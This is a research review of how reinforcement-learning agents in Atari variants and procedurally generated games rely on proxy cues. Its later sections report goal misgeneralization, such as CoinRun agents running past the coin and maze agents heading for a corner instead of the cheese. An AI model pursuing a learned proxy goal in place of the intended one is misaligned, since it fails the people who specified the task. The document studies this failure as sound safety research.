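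**Asterix.** Here the player moves between horizontal lines, collecting useful objects and avoiding lyres, which cost a life. The variant switches to a mode with Obelix as the hero. In the list of variants it carries the remark "more difficult", yet people scored higher in it, C51's score rose more than tenfold, and IMPALA's rose to 68 times its original level. One possible reason is that the objects are worth more. Asterix has objects of different value, among them one worth 100 points and another worth 200. Suppose a variant multiplies the value of every object by k and the agent plays exactly as before. Its score and the score of random play both grow by the factor k, and the performance change is

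PC = [k(S − R) − (S − R)] / (S − R) = k − 1

With k = 10, unchanged play would look like a 900% gain, and an agent that collected only half as many objects would still appear to gain 400%. Subtracting the random-play score doesn't correct for this. But higher values can't fully explain the results, because they would have raised all the scores by the same factor, and DQN's score fell by 63%. Some networks evidently handled the new mode much better than others. To compare them, a tester should count the objects each one collected and the lyres it hit.

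### Simplifications with the points still in place

Frostbite supports the researchers' argument better. The player hops across a river on drifting ice floes and earns 10 points for each white floe in the first level. In the variant, the floes stand still, but the rules and rewards are the same. Jumping onto a stationary floe is surely no harder than jumping onto a moving one.

DQN nevertheless fell from 5,431 points to 198, M-DQN from 8,349 to 28, and IMPALA and i-DQN to zero. PPO, weak in the original game with 301 points, averaged 9 in the variant, which is less than one successful jump per game. Neither difficulty nor a missing source of points can explain these drops. Each agent must therefore either not jump, perhaps because it waits for a floe to drift into a certain position, or jump and miss. An agent that had learned to aim ahead of a moving floe should land in the water on the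 side towards which the floe drifted in the original game. Such an agent would have been following the intended cue, the floe, but with a rule that works only while floes move.

The Space Invaders variants come closer to a test of a particular cue. They shift the player's protective shields sideways by one pixel or by three, with these results:

| Agent | Original | Shields moved by one pixel | Shields moved by three pixels |
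|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

A person would hardly notice either shift. If these networks shrink the screen from 160 pixels across to 84, as PPO's preprocessing does, a one-pixel shift on the screen becomes a shift of about half a pixel in the network's input. DQN's score fell by 69% with the one-pixel shift and by 89% with the larger one. PPO and IMPALA showed no clear loss, so the game had not become much harder.

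Performance drops more as the shields shift further, which is stronger evidence that the shift causes the drop than a single variant could provide. The agent may have learned which screen positions are safe, using position as a proxy for cover because the two always coincide in training. It would then stand up to three pixels out of place when the shields shift, exposed on one side, whereas an agent that looks at the shields to take cover would move with them. But a network that is merely very sensitive to small changes would also do worse as the shift grows, and only data on the ship's positions could distinguish the two explanations.

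### Failure to adapt, or a shortcut?

There is good evidence that trained networks often fail to adapt. In 22 of the 32 variants, PPO's confidence interval lies entirely below its interval for the original game, and the same is true of IMPALA in 18. Some of those variants are harder or take away points, but this is not the case for Frostbite or the second Freeway variant, where several networks trained with different methods also fail.

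Agents can score higher on a simplified game when their policy happens to suit it. One variant of Star Gunner, a shooting game, stops the flying enemies in place. IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000, DQN's from 59,000 to 235,000 and M-DQN's from 63,000 to 191,000, but PPO's dropped from 29,000 to 4,000.

Calling the failures shortcuts requires more evidence, and the visual variants count against that reading. When the team turned the player's own figure red in Boxing, all six networks fell to between −7 and −1 points, though most had scored above 90 out of 100 before the change. As with the red paddle and ball in Breakout, the networks seem to have stopped recognizing something they were right to track, in this case their own boxer.

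In River Raid, the player flies along a river and earns points by shooting targets. PPO's score falls from 16,186 to 933 in a variant where the player can fire only in critical situations, but any player who can rarely shoot is bound to score less. In another variant, which changes only the colours, PPO scores just 368. Since changing the colours does more harm than changing the rules, the lower score under the changed rules can't count as evidence that PPO uses a particular cue.

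The networks also fail on different variants. Amidar has one variant that changes the look of the player's figure and another that changes the look of the enemies. PPO's score dropped from 1,052 to 271 with the new player figure but rose to 1,313 with the new enemies. i-DQN's score went from 666 to 529 with the new player figure, well within the margin of error, and to 70 with the new enemies. The results in Freeway were similarly mixed. Each network seems to need its own set of details to stay the same, and the method or chance seems to determine which ones. If all these agents had found the same easy shortcut in the game, they should fail on the same variants.

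The scores don't fully support the claim that "agents consistently learn shortcuts." In Pong, the decision tree had identified a proxy cue before the test, and LazyEnemy separated that cue from the ball. The other variants weren't built around a cue identified in advance. Most started from the question of whether a person would find the game easier, which doesn't identify a cue the agent might be using.

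### Editing the source code instead of the memory

One reason researchers chose these variants is that editing the console's memory mostly limits them to removing or freezing things, such as the monkeys in Kangaroo or the cars in Freeway. Delfosse and colleagues built JAXtari partly to get around this limit. In its rewritten games, researchers can also swap objects' images, change their sizes and collision rules, turn a bonus into a penalty, or deduct points for punching. They can make a change before the game starts, so it becomes part of the rules, or adjust the game's state after every step. They can also combine changes freely.

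Some of the 25 entries in the Kangaroo list would properly test a cue when used in pairs. For example, one mirrors the positions of the ladders, and another makes the ladders look like ropes but leaves them where they are. If an agent has learned to climb to the joey by remembering how far to walk on each floor, the change to ropes should not affect it, but it should go to the wrong place when the ladders are mirrored. An agent that recognizes ladders by sight should find them in their new positions but might hesitate at the ropes. One Pong entry keeps the displayed score at zero, which would test whether an agent reads the score, as the Amidar agent of Atrey and colleagues seemed to do.

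Training speed also matters, because researchers who find a suspicious result will want to train new agents to check it. With 2,048 games running in parallel on one graphics processor, a PPO agent that learns from pixels completes 100 million steps in less than an hour.

Delfosse and colleagues first trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on the ready-made variants without further training. Seven of the 15 games, including Freeway, Frostbite and Seaquest, are among those that people played in the 2025 study. The other eight include Tennis, Enduro and Skiing. The agents trained for 10 million steps (40 million frames), with three seeds per game and the smaller standard network. Performance fell for most combinations of game and variant and rarely improved. Simplified variants lowered performance in several games, as did variants that changed only the images and not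 the gameplay.

The result therefore holds for new games, newly written code and a shorter training time, so the earlier drops are unlikely to have come from faulty memory edits. But the collapse when only the images were swapped, like the River Raid colour results, is evidence of brittleness at least as much as of shortcuts. The agents' training may have contributed, because the JAXtari team had switched off the random repetition of actions that Blüml and colleagues used, and a more predictable game is easier to memorise.

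Delfosse and colleagues also report the absolute performance change, which ignores the sign, and interpret values well above zero as evidence of consistent collapses. The measure doesn't establish this, because chance alone pushes the average absolute change above zero. If a variant had no effect and the measured change scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average absolute change would still be about 0.16. Large improvements would also raise it, so the signed values are the better way to identify collapses.

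The interpretation of those values depends on the mix of variants. Lower scores are to be expected in some of them, such as Beam Rider with a single life, Gravitar with fuel that runs out five times as fast and Seaquest with a penalty for shooting. The team therefore recommends that researchers report visual changes, changed dynamics, changed rewards, simplifications and harder variants separately. No people played the new variants, so human scores can't be used to check which of them are easier.

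The rewritten games are imperfect substitutes for the originals. To find mistakes, the team had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation and another compare those rules with the code. People then played the original and rewritten games side by side. In Frostbite, the player can reverse a row of floes by giving up one block of the igloo, but in the rewritten code the player lost no block once the igloo was complete. The second model flagged this exception because it wasn't in any manual, and a human player confirmed that the original game has it too.

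PPO agents have similar learning curves in both versions, which is enough for comparing learning methods, but a test of cues depends on finer details. The shortcut in Pong exists only because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely. A rewritten opponent that reacts slightly later could be just as hard to beat but make the shortcut much less reliable, and neither the rule check nor the learning curves would reveal the difference. Anyone who uses the rewritten Pong to study this shortcut should first remeasure the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, which is easy because the program stores both at every step.

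## Object-based agents on the same variants

Changing how the scene is encoded should fix a failure like the one in Boxing, where the networks lost track of their own boxer once he turned red. It should not fix an agent that follows the wrong object if that object is still in the input. Researchers can therefore learn something about the cause of a failure by training agents with the same method on different encodings of the same screen. The comparison is imperfect because a new encoding can also change which cue is easiest to learn.

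### Six descriptions of one screen

The 2025 HackAtari study tested PPO agents with six object-based inputs as well as the full image. Four come from OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), a method for removing the background from the screen that Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025). Object masks keep each object's appearance and blank out everything else. Binary masks turn every object into a white rectangle, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate image layer. The fifth input, the semantic vector, is a list of numbers such as the objects' positions. The sixth, which SCoBots use, is a set of relations between objects, such as the distance between two paddles.

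The table shows how average scores changed from the original game to the variant for five of the seven kinds of agent.

| Game and variant | Full image | Binary masks | Planes | Semantic vector | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,230 → 2,230 |
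| Freeway, stop all cars | 31 → 7.56 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, floes standing still | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |

Recolouring did almost nothing to the agents in the last four columns, which was close to guaranteed, since a white rectangle stays white whatever colour the boxer is. Agents with object masks, which keep the colours, fell from 216 to 99 in Breakout and from 94 to 80 in Boxing. Because recolouring doesn't change the right way to play, the result still shows that the pixel networks' collapse in these variants came from their encoding.

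Object-based inputs are also vulnerable to visual changes. When the enemies in Amidar were changed to pigs, the binary-mask agents scored about the same (525 to 513), but scores fell from 527 to 108 for the planes agents, from 357 to 25 for the semantic-vector agents and from 116 to 18 for SCoBots. The program that extracts the objects probably assigns pigs a different object type, which would put the enemies in a layer or list position where the agents had never seen them. The binary-mask agents see a pig as a white rectangle, like any other object, so a change of type would not affect them.

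Most of the gameplay changes hurt object-based agents about as much as pixel agents. None of them coped with stationary ice floes or a new maze, and all scored zero in Kangaroo without monkeys, where the points were no longer available. SCoBots did best, losing 20% overall on the 15 variants that people also played. They lost about 85% or more in BankHeist, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, but less than 30% in nine others. In most of those nine they lost nothing or improved, though some of the nine are recolourings, and in several others the agents had not played well to begin with.

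SCoBots' score of 17 points in LazyEnemy is surprising because the decision tree in the earlier Pong experiments based its moves on the opponent's paddle. The SCoBots team had also trained a version without the opponent in its list of objects, and the later study may have used that version. If so, the score isn't evidence that relations between objects protect an agent from this shortcut.

### Shorter training, and scenery that the masks remove

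The agents in this comparison differ in training length as well as input. The pixel PPO agents trained five times as long as the masked-image agents and ten times as long as the SCoBots of the 2024 paper. Longer training can raise the original score and make an agent more specialized, and both would increase the drop on a variant.

On River Raid, the pixel agent in the OCCAM paper scored 7,849, about the same as the agents with masked images, which scored between 7,939 and 8,160. The pixel agent in the table scored 16,186, so its higher score is probably due more to its longer training than to its richer input.

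A second River Raid experiment shows that masking can remove information an agent needs. OCCAM removes the river because it is background, not an object. This did no harm in the ordinary game, but in a variant with a straight river, the masked agents fell to between 2,705 and 2,932, while the pixel agent still scored 6,689. The river takes the same course in every ordinary game, so an agent that can't see the banks can learn where they are from the objects it passes or from how long it has been flying. The encoding left the agent little to use besides these proxy cues.

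The same thing may be happening in Ms. Pac-Man, because the masks also remove the walls of the maze. An agent without walls in its input has to memorize where they are, so it is bound to fail when they move. Pixel agents also fail when the walls move, so the missing walls can't be the whole explanation. But the case shows that a poor encoding can lead an agent to use the wrong cue, because the encoding determines which cues are available.

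### OCCAM in Pong

Colour plays no part in LazyEnemy, where the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball approaches the agent. Blüml and colleagues tested the OCCAM agents on it and on a variant that hides the opponent:

| Input | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
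| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| Semantic vector | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All the masked agents won in LazyEnemy, so they mostly followed the ball, even though the proxy cue, the opponent, was visible throughout training. The semantic vector gave the ball's exact position without flicker or background, but the agents trained on it lost every point. A clean description of the scene is evidently not enough to make an agent use the intended cue.

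The OCCAM paper attributes the masked agents' success to the masks combined with a property of convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods. The ball bounces off the agent's paddle, so the two are often close together, whereas the opponent is always on the far side of the screen. A network that picks up nearby relations most easily would learn to use the ball. The semantic vector has no such neighbourhoods, which is consistent with its failure. But pixel agents use the same kind of network and did much worse than the masked ones, so removing the background must matter too. It is not obvious why it should matter in Pong, which has so little background.

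The same agent can also perform differently on the two variants. Agents using binary masks, class masks or planes played perfectly when the opponent disappeared but lost about ten points when it froze. General confusion is an unlikely reason, since a missing paddle is surely stranger than a frozen one. More plausibly, these agents could play using the ball alone but still gave some weight to the opponent when they saw it. The confidence intervals are wide (−2 to 20 for binary masks in LazyEnemy), and the ranking was different in the HackAtari study, with planes at 17 and object masks at 12. Even so, passing the removal test clearly doesn't guarantee that an agent will pass the decoupling test.

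A follow-up paper, *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), reports that object planes substantially improve zero-shot robustness to altered Atari games, and that adding them to the raw pixels is better than using pixels alone. A combined input would also restore the river and the maze.

### Coordinates relative to the player

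The semantic vector gives each object's position on the screen, measured from a fixed corner. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a bad choice, because what an agent should do usually depends on where things are relative to itself. They subtract the position and velocity of one chosen object, the anchor, from those of every object:

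p̃ᵢ = pᵢ − p_anchor  and  ṽᵢ = vᵢ − v_anchor

In most Atari games the anchor is the player's own figure. In Asterix, for example, the player collects cauldrons. Suppose Asterix is on platform 1 in column 0, written (1, 0), and a cauldron is at (1, 5). Later, Asterix is at (3, 4) and a cauldron is at (3, 9). With these absolute coordinates as input, the network has to learn separately to go right in each case. Subtracting Asterix's position puts the cauldron at (0, 5) both times, so whatever the agent learns about the first case applies to the second.

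The formula also means that shifting the whole scene doesn't affect the agent. If everything moves by b, the network's input stays the same, because (pᵢ + b) − (p_anchor + b) = pᵢ − p_anchor.

ORBiT, the team's agent, feeds these coordinates to a transformer, a network that relates every object to every other. In this design, the transformer ignores the order in which the objects are listed. The control, OCT, is the same transformer with absolute coordinates. The researchers made a similar pair from a simpler network, PPObj, and added a pixel-based PPO agent. They trained all five agents with PPO on 13 Atari games, using object positions from OCAtari for the object-based agents. Each agent trained for 40 million frames with five seeds, so training length does not confound the comparison.

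Relative coordinates greatly improved ordinary play. The average human-normalized score rose from 0.54 for OCT to 1.10 for ORBiT, and from 0.62 to 0.77 for the simpler network. Pixel PPO reached 0.69. In Asterix, ORBiT averaged 213,542 points and OCT 10,848, but the simpler network gained almost nothing (1,226 to 1,265), so the encoding alone doesn't explain ORBiT's higher score there.

An experiment with a custom game called Tag, in which the player chases a moving target among distracting objects, helps to explain the benefit. ORBiT made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor but only 1.4 with a fixed landmark as anchor, close to OCT's 1.8. A landmark protects against shifts as well as the player does, but it doesn't directly give the agent the distance from player to target, which the agent seems to need.

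### What the 4% loss covers

To measure robustness, Derstroff and colleagues use retained performance,

ρ = (r_var − r_min) / (r_org − r_min)

where r_var is the return in the variant, r_org the return in the original game and r_min the lowest return possible. A value of 1 means no loss. On the HackAtari variants ORBiT lost 4% and OCT 30%. The simpler network lost 7% with relative coordinates and 62% with absolute ones. The agents had trained on 13 games, but the variants covered only ten of them, with one variant per game. These are the results outside Pong:

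| Game and variant | ORBiT | OCT | Pixel PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien, last egg | 1,511 → 1,584 | 474 → 100 | 1,644 → 1,908 |
| Amidar, pig enemies | 195 → 189 | 105 → 185 | 578 → 591 |
| Boxing, positions switched | 90 → 92 | −11 → −11 | 92 → 91 |
| Breakout, gravity | 330 → 277 | 323 → 273 | 205 → 185 |
| Freeway, stopped cars with a tunnel | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
| Frostbite, floes standing still | 261 → 215 | 258 → 118 | 285 → 46 |
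| Kangaroo, random start | 3,526 → 3,406 | 4,946 → 4,828 | 6,188 → 6,006 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,449 → 214 | 217 → 413 | 3,907 → 466 |
| Space Invaders, left shield gone | 513 → 530 | 424 → 388 | 735 → 622 |

ORBiT's advantage over OCT comes mainly from Alien, Freeway, Frostbite and Pong. The Freeway and Frostbite results are more interesting because stopping the cars or floes does not shift the scene, so the formula does not guarantee that ORBiT can handle the change. An agent that has learned the distance to the next floe can apparently still use it when the floe stops drifting, at least more often than an agent that has learned positions on the screen. This suggests that encoding was a cause of the earlier Frostbite failures. However, ORBiT's 261 points are a poor score even in the normal game, so the result is weak evidence about the agents that had been scoring thousands.

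The averages use only the middle half of the results, so the 4% hardly reflects ORBiT's drop to about the level of random play in the new maze. Retained performance can also be high for an agent that never learned the game. OCT never learned to play Boxing, but its retained performance there is 100% because it scored −11 points before and after the change.

Pixel PPO lost only 7% on these variants, so relative coordinates mostly fix a weakness that absolute coordinates introduced. This agent also coped far better in Freeway and Boxing than the pixel agent in the 2025 HackAtari study, on what seem to be the same variants. The earlier agent trained five times as long, which again suggests that long training makes a network more specialized.

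### The opponent is still there

Relative coordinates don't remove the proxy cue in Pong, because they make the opponent's position easier to use, just as they do the ball's. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 100 and the ball and the opponent are both at 140. Both appear in the input as +40, and the agent can score equally well by following either number.

Derstroff and colleagues ran one HackAtari variant of Pong, the one that hides the opponent, and a separate test that shifts the whole scene on the screen:

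| Agent | Normal Pong | Scene shifted | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORBiT | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| PPObj, relative | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| OCT | 18 | −15 | −20 |
| PPObj, absolute | 18 | −9 | −19 |
| Pixel PPO | 17 | −19 | 17 |

ORBiT and the simpler network with relative coordinates kept winning without the opponent, so they can find the ball without using it as a cue. This does not show whether the opponent would mislead them when present. Three kinds of OCCAM agent also played perfectly with the opponent hidden but lost about ten points in LazyEnemy, a test that the ORBiT team did not run.

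The shifted scene is the neutral control that earlier Pong experiments lacked. It keeps the ball level with the opponent and doesn't change how to play, but both agents with absolute coordinates still lost badly. Their collapse when the opponent disappeared is weak evidence that they had been following it, because they also fail when the cues are unchanged. The semantic-vector agents in the OCCAM and HackAtari experiments also used absolute coordinates, so the same doubt applies to their losses in LazyEnemy. The doubt is weaker there because LazyEnemy leaves every object within its usual range of positions.

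Pixel PPO is the exception. It kept its 17 points with the opponent hidden, whereas the PPO networks in the SCoBots experiments fell to the level of random play. Shorter training can't explain the difference, since the newer agents trained for twice as long. Before relying on the result, it would be worth checking that the paddle was absent from the images these agents received.

### COMET and the causal model of Pong

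If the problem is that the ball and the opponent are always at the same height, a causal model might separate the two. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, using a tool called COMET. They argue that object-based input alone doesn't break the correlation between ball and opponent, but that an agent that knew the game's causal rules could act on only the ball.

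COMET works out a game's rules from the console's memory. It uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to match each object's properties to bytes of memory. It might find that the ball's height is the value of a certain byte minus 14. It then looks for the rule that updates this byte, such as adding a second byte at every step, and repeats the search for each new byte until it has covered everything relevant. A language model labels the results, for example naming the second byte "the ball's vertical speed". The data came from about 8,000 steps of one game played by a person.

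In Pong, the tool correctly found the bytes for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed, but it modelled the opponent as moving at the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves towards the ball's height. The regression returned equality because the two speeds matched nearly all the time and equality is the simpler formula. The method therefore relied on the correlation it was intended to avoid relying on.

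This error might not hurt an agent much. In the extracted model, the ball still moves by its own speed, so an agent planning with the model could work out where to meet the ball and would mispredict only the opponent, but nobody has tried this. Dillies and colleagues report extracted models for Pong and Freeway, but they trained no agent on either and ran none on a variant.

The researchers suggest two remedies. One is to ask a language model to pick the more sensible rule. The other is to change the ball's speed in memory and see whether the opponent's update rule follows directly. They had already edited memory by hand to check other parts of the models. In Freeway, for example, the regression's model of the cars' movement had included a byte that stays at −1 until the game ends, but changing that byte had no effect on the cars' speed. COMET did not yet make such interventions itself.

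## Moving the goal in procedurally generated levels

COMET was limited to the correlations already in Pong. With a level generator, researchers can choose how often two cues occur together. They can keep the goal in one place during training, then move it for the test and see where the agent goes.

### New levels and changed generators

The usual Procgen test uses unseen levels from the same generator as the training levels, so it can't detect whether an agent relies on a proxy cue that the generator puts into every level. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right and ignores coins will succeed on any number of new levels.

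Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the difference precisely. For a given true goal and proxy goal, they call a level non-distinguishing if

{best policies for the proxy goal} ⊆ {best policies for the true goal}

so that an agent loses nothing by pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is distinguishing if at least one of the best policies for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. Non-distinguishing levels never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy perfectly, whether it trains on a hundred of them or a million.

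Moving the goal usually shows whether an agent uses the intended cue, but not always. In a maze where the goal is a piece of cheese, a mouse that heads for the corner will still get the cheese if the cheese is on the way.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. Agents from several training runs competently reached the end of the level, often going straight past the coin.

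Brittleness is a less likely explanation here than in most of the Atari variants. The terrain and enemies came from the same generator as in training, and the coin looked the same. The only new features were a coin in the middle of a level and an end wall with no coin beside it. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so the change had not disrupted their play in general.

### Losing a skill or pursuing another goal

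Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. If an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, they counted a capability failure. If it reached the end but missed the coin, they counted it as having pursued the wrong goal. However, they measured capability failures only on levels like those used in training, so their count doesn't show how often moving the coin caused an agent to die or get stuck.

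They also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the path comes from an agent heading for some goal R. The other is that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to what is directly in front of it. Each explanation averages over many possible goals or rules, weighted by a prior η:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

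Goal misgeneralization means that the reward in the new setting is low but p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. The team tried this out in a gridworld, a board of 20 by 20 squares on which the player moves up, down, left or right. They generated four kinds of path:

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
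| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. For the path to the goal's old location, the gap of 15.9 makes the path about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The random path lasts up to 50 steps. Fifty random choices among four moves have a probability of 4⁻⁵⁰, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3, almost exactly the figure for the device explanation.

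The researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, so the figures check the definition but are not evidence about a trained network. They also show why the test needs to include reward, since the misguided path looks just as goal-directed as the two successful ones and only its low reward distinguishes it. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the team relied on the agents' visible behavior.

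In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. They used some of the choices to calculate a score for every object with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the agents mostly had consistent preferences in situations they hadn't been trained on.

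### How many coins does an indifferent agent collect?

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. A coin count therefore means little without a base rate. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured this rate. A baseline player that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels.

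The 59% figure is only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, so it is weak evidence that the agent usually goes for the coin. The gap is too large to be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points if the baseline also played 50,000 levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

A player can collect more coins by surviving longer, even if it remains just as indifferent to them. If the baseline player survives long enough to reach the coin's position in 80% of levels and touches the coin in 69% of those, it collects about 55% of the coins. A player that survives that long in 85% of levels and touches the coin at the same rate collects about 59%.

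But a baseline with less skill than the agent can't show whether survival is the whole explanation. Langosco and colleagues instead used the rate at which an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. Their trained agent missed visible coins less often than expected from this baseline, even though the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The coin therefore seems to have had some influence on the agent. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable because their baselines differed, as a member of Langosco's team confirmed to Armstrong's team.

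Individual levels can be more revealing than the totals. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it indefinitely, although the coin was visible behind the agent. An agent pursuing the coin would have turned back. One level is not enough to establish a rate, but researchers could count how often an agent leaves a reachable coin behind and never returns. Coins the agent touches by accident would not distort that count.

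Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent that misses the coin has misgeneralized its goal only if it was capable of collecting the coin. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. The paper provisionally counts an agent as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with a little further training.

A second experiment by Armstrong and colleagues comes close to testing this. Their method, ACE, used unrewarded images from 50 new levels to generate two goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin, that both fitted the training rewards. A person could then choose the coin by picking one of two images. After another 100,000 steps of training towards that goal, 0.05% of the original training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at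 the wall. The agent presumably had most of the necessary skill already. However, ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on moved coins, so it is hard to say how good 71.70% is.

### Through the wall

Even a perfect base rate would not show what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. The agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the tall wall at the end of the level. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish between these goals, because both take the agent to the same place.

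Langosco and colleagues used a second variant, in which the agent could pass through the end wall, to test whether it was heading for the wall or had learned to move right. An agent heading for the wall should stay there or come back after passing through, while one that had learned to move right should keep going. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, still moving right. If the trials were independent, the true rate of stopping at the wall is below about 2.6%, with 95% confidence.

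In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin, so the agent never had a reason to stop at the wall. This weakens the test, because an agent drawn to the wall might run through it out of habit. But that would not explain why the agent kept going with the wall behind it, so "move right" remains the better description.

Like A3C, PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The team compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept running.

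Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall and wrongly predicted that it would stop there. Saliency maps of the critic highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin, so they would have supported the same wrong prediction.

Langosco and colleagues interpret the disagreement to mean that the actor and critic learned different proxy goals. A simpler interpretation is that the critic learned to forecast points. During training, an agent beside the end wall was about to receive 10 points, so a high estimate there was accurate and need not represent a goal. The actor had to choose moves, and moving right was nearly always a good choice. The two share most of their network, but, as with the A2C agent in Amidar, the trained actor does not use the critic's estimate. An inference from one component to the whole agent is therefore a hypothesis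 that researchers still have to test on the agent's behaviour. This applies less to DQN, whose estimates determine its moves.

### Cheese in the corner

Running right may seem too simple a habit to call a goal. The maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is more convincing evidence that an agent can learn an unintended goal. A mouse moves through a newly generated maze to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the team put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the corner. It had to find a route through walls it had never seen, so a fixed sequence of moves or a preference for one direction would not have been enough.

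During training, the goal object was always in the same place, and the agent learned to go to the place rather than the object. In a related test where the goal had no fixed place, an agent trained to reach yellow lines usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the cheese maze with new code and a different corner, and gave their agents a 15 by 15 grid marking each cell's contents, much like the object planes in the Atari experiments. Agents trained with the cheese always or nearly always in the corner still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The cheese's position was explicit in the input, so difficulty in picking it out of an image can't explain the failure. The same team also built a maze in which the cheese always lay on a dish during training. Moving them apart decouples the cheese from another object rather than from a particular location.

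### Keys and chests

An agent can also learn to pursue something that is useful only as a means to reward. In keys and chests, adapted from the Procgen game Heist, the player collects keys in a maze and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested them on levels with twice as many keys as chests.

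Each key opens only one chest, so collecting every key is good play when there are five keys and ten chests. With ten keys and five chests, half the keys are useless, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest.

The game shows the keys the player has collected as icons in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. The player can't pick up these icons, so the agent seems to have been responding to the look of a key, whether or not it was useful.

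The score is a poor measure of this behaviour. The team discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step during training, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of the last chest by only about 10%. The agent scored much lower on the test levels than on the training levels, but that comparison is only fair if the player can open the same number of chests in both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the maximum at three chests in both by using three keys and ten chests for training, and ten keys and three chests for testing.

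A game by Shah and colleagues has a similar structure. The player collects apples to earn points while monsters chase it. Shields earn no points but protect the player from a monster. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and was then tested in 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields worthless. It kept collecting them anyway, and gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It did not switch entirely to shields, so its behavior fell between the intended goal and the proxy.

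### Why a predicted mistake counts for more than a low score

In all these experiments, the researchers could predict where an agent following the wrong cue would go. This matters because few of the many faults that can lower an agent's score would also lead it to that particular place.

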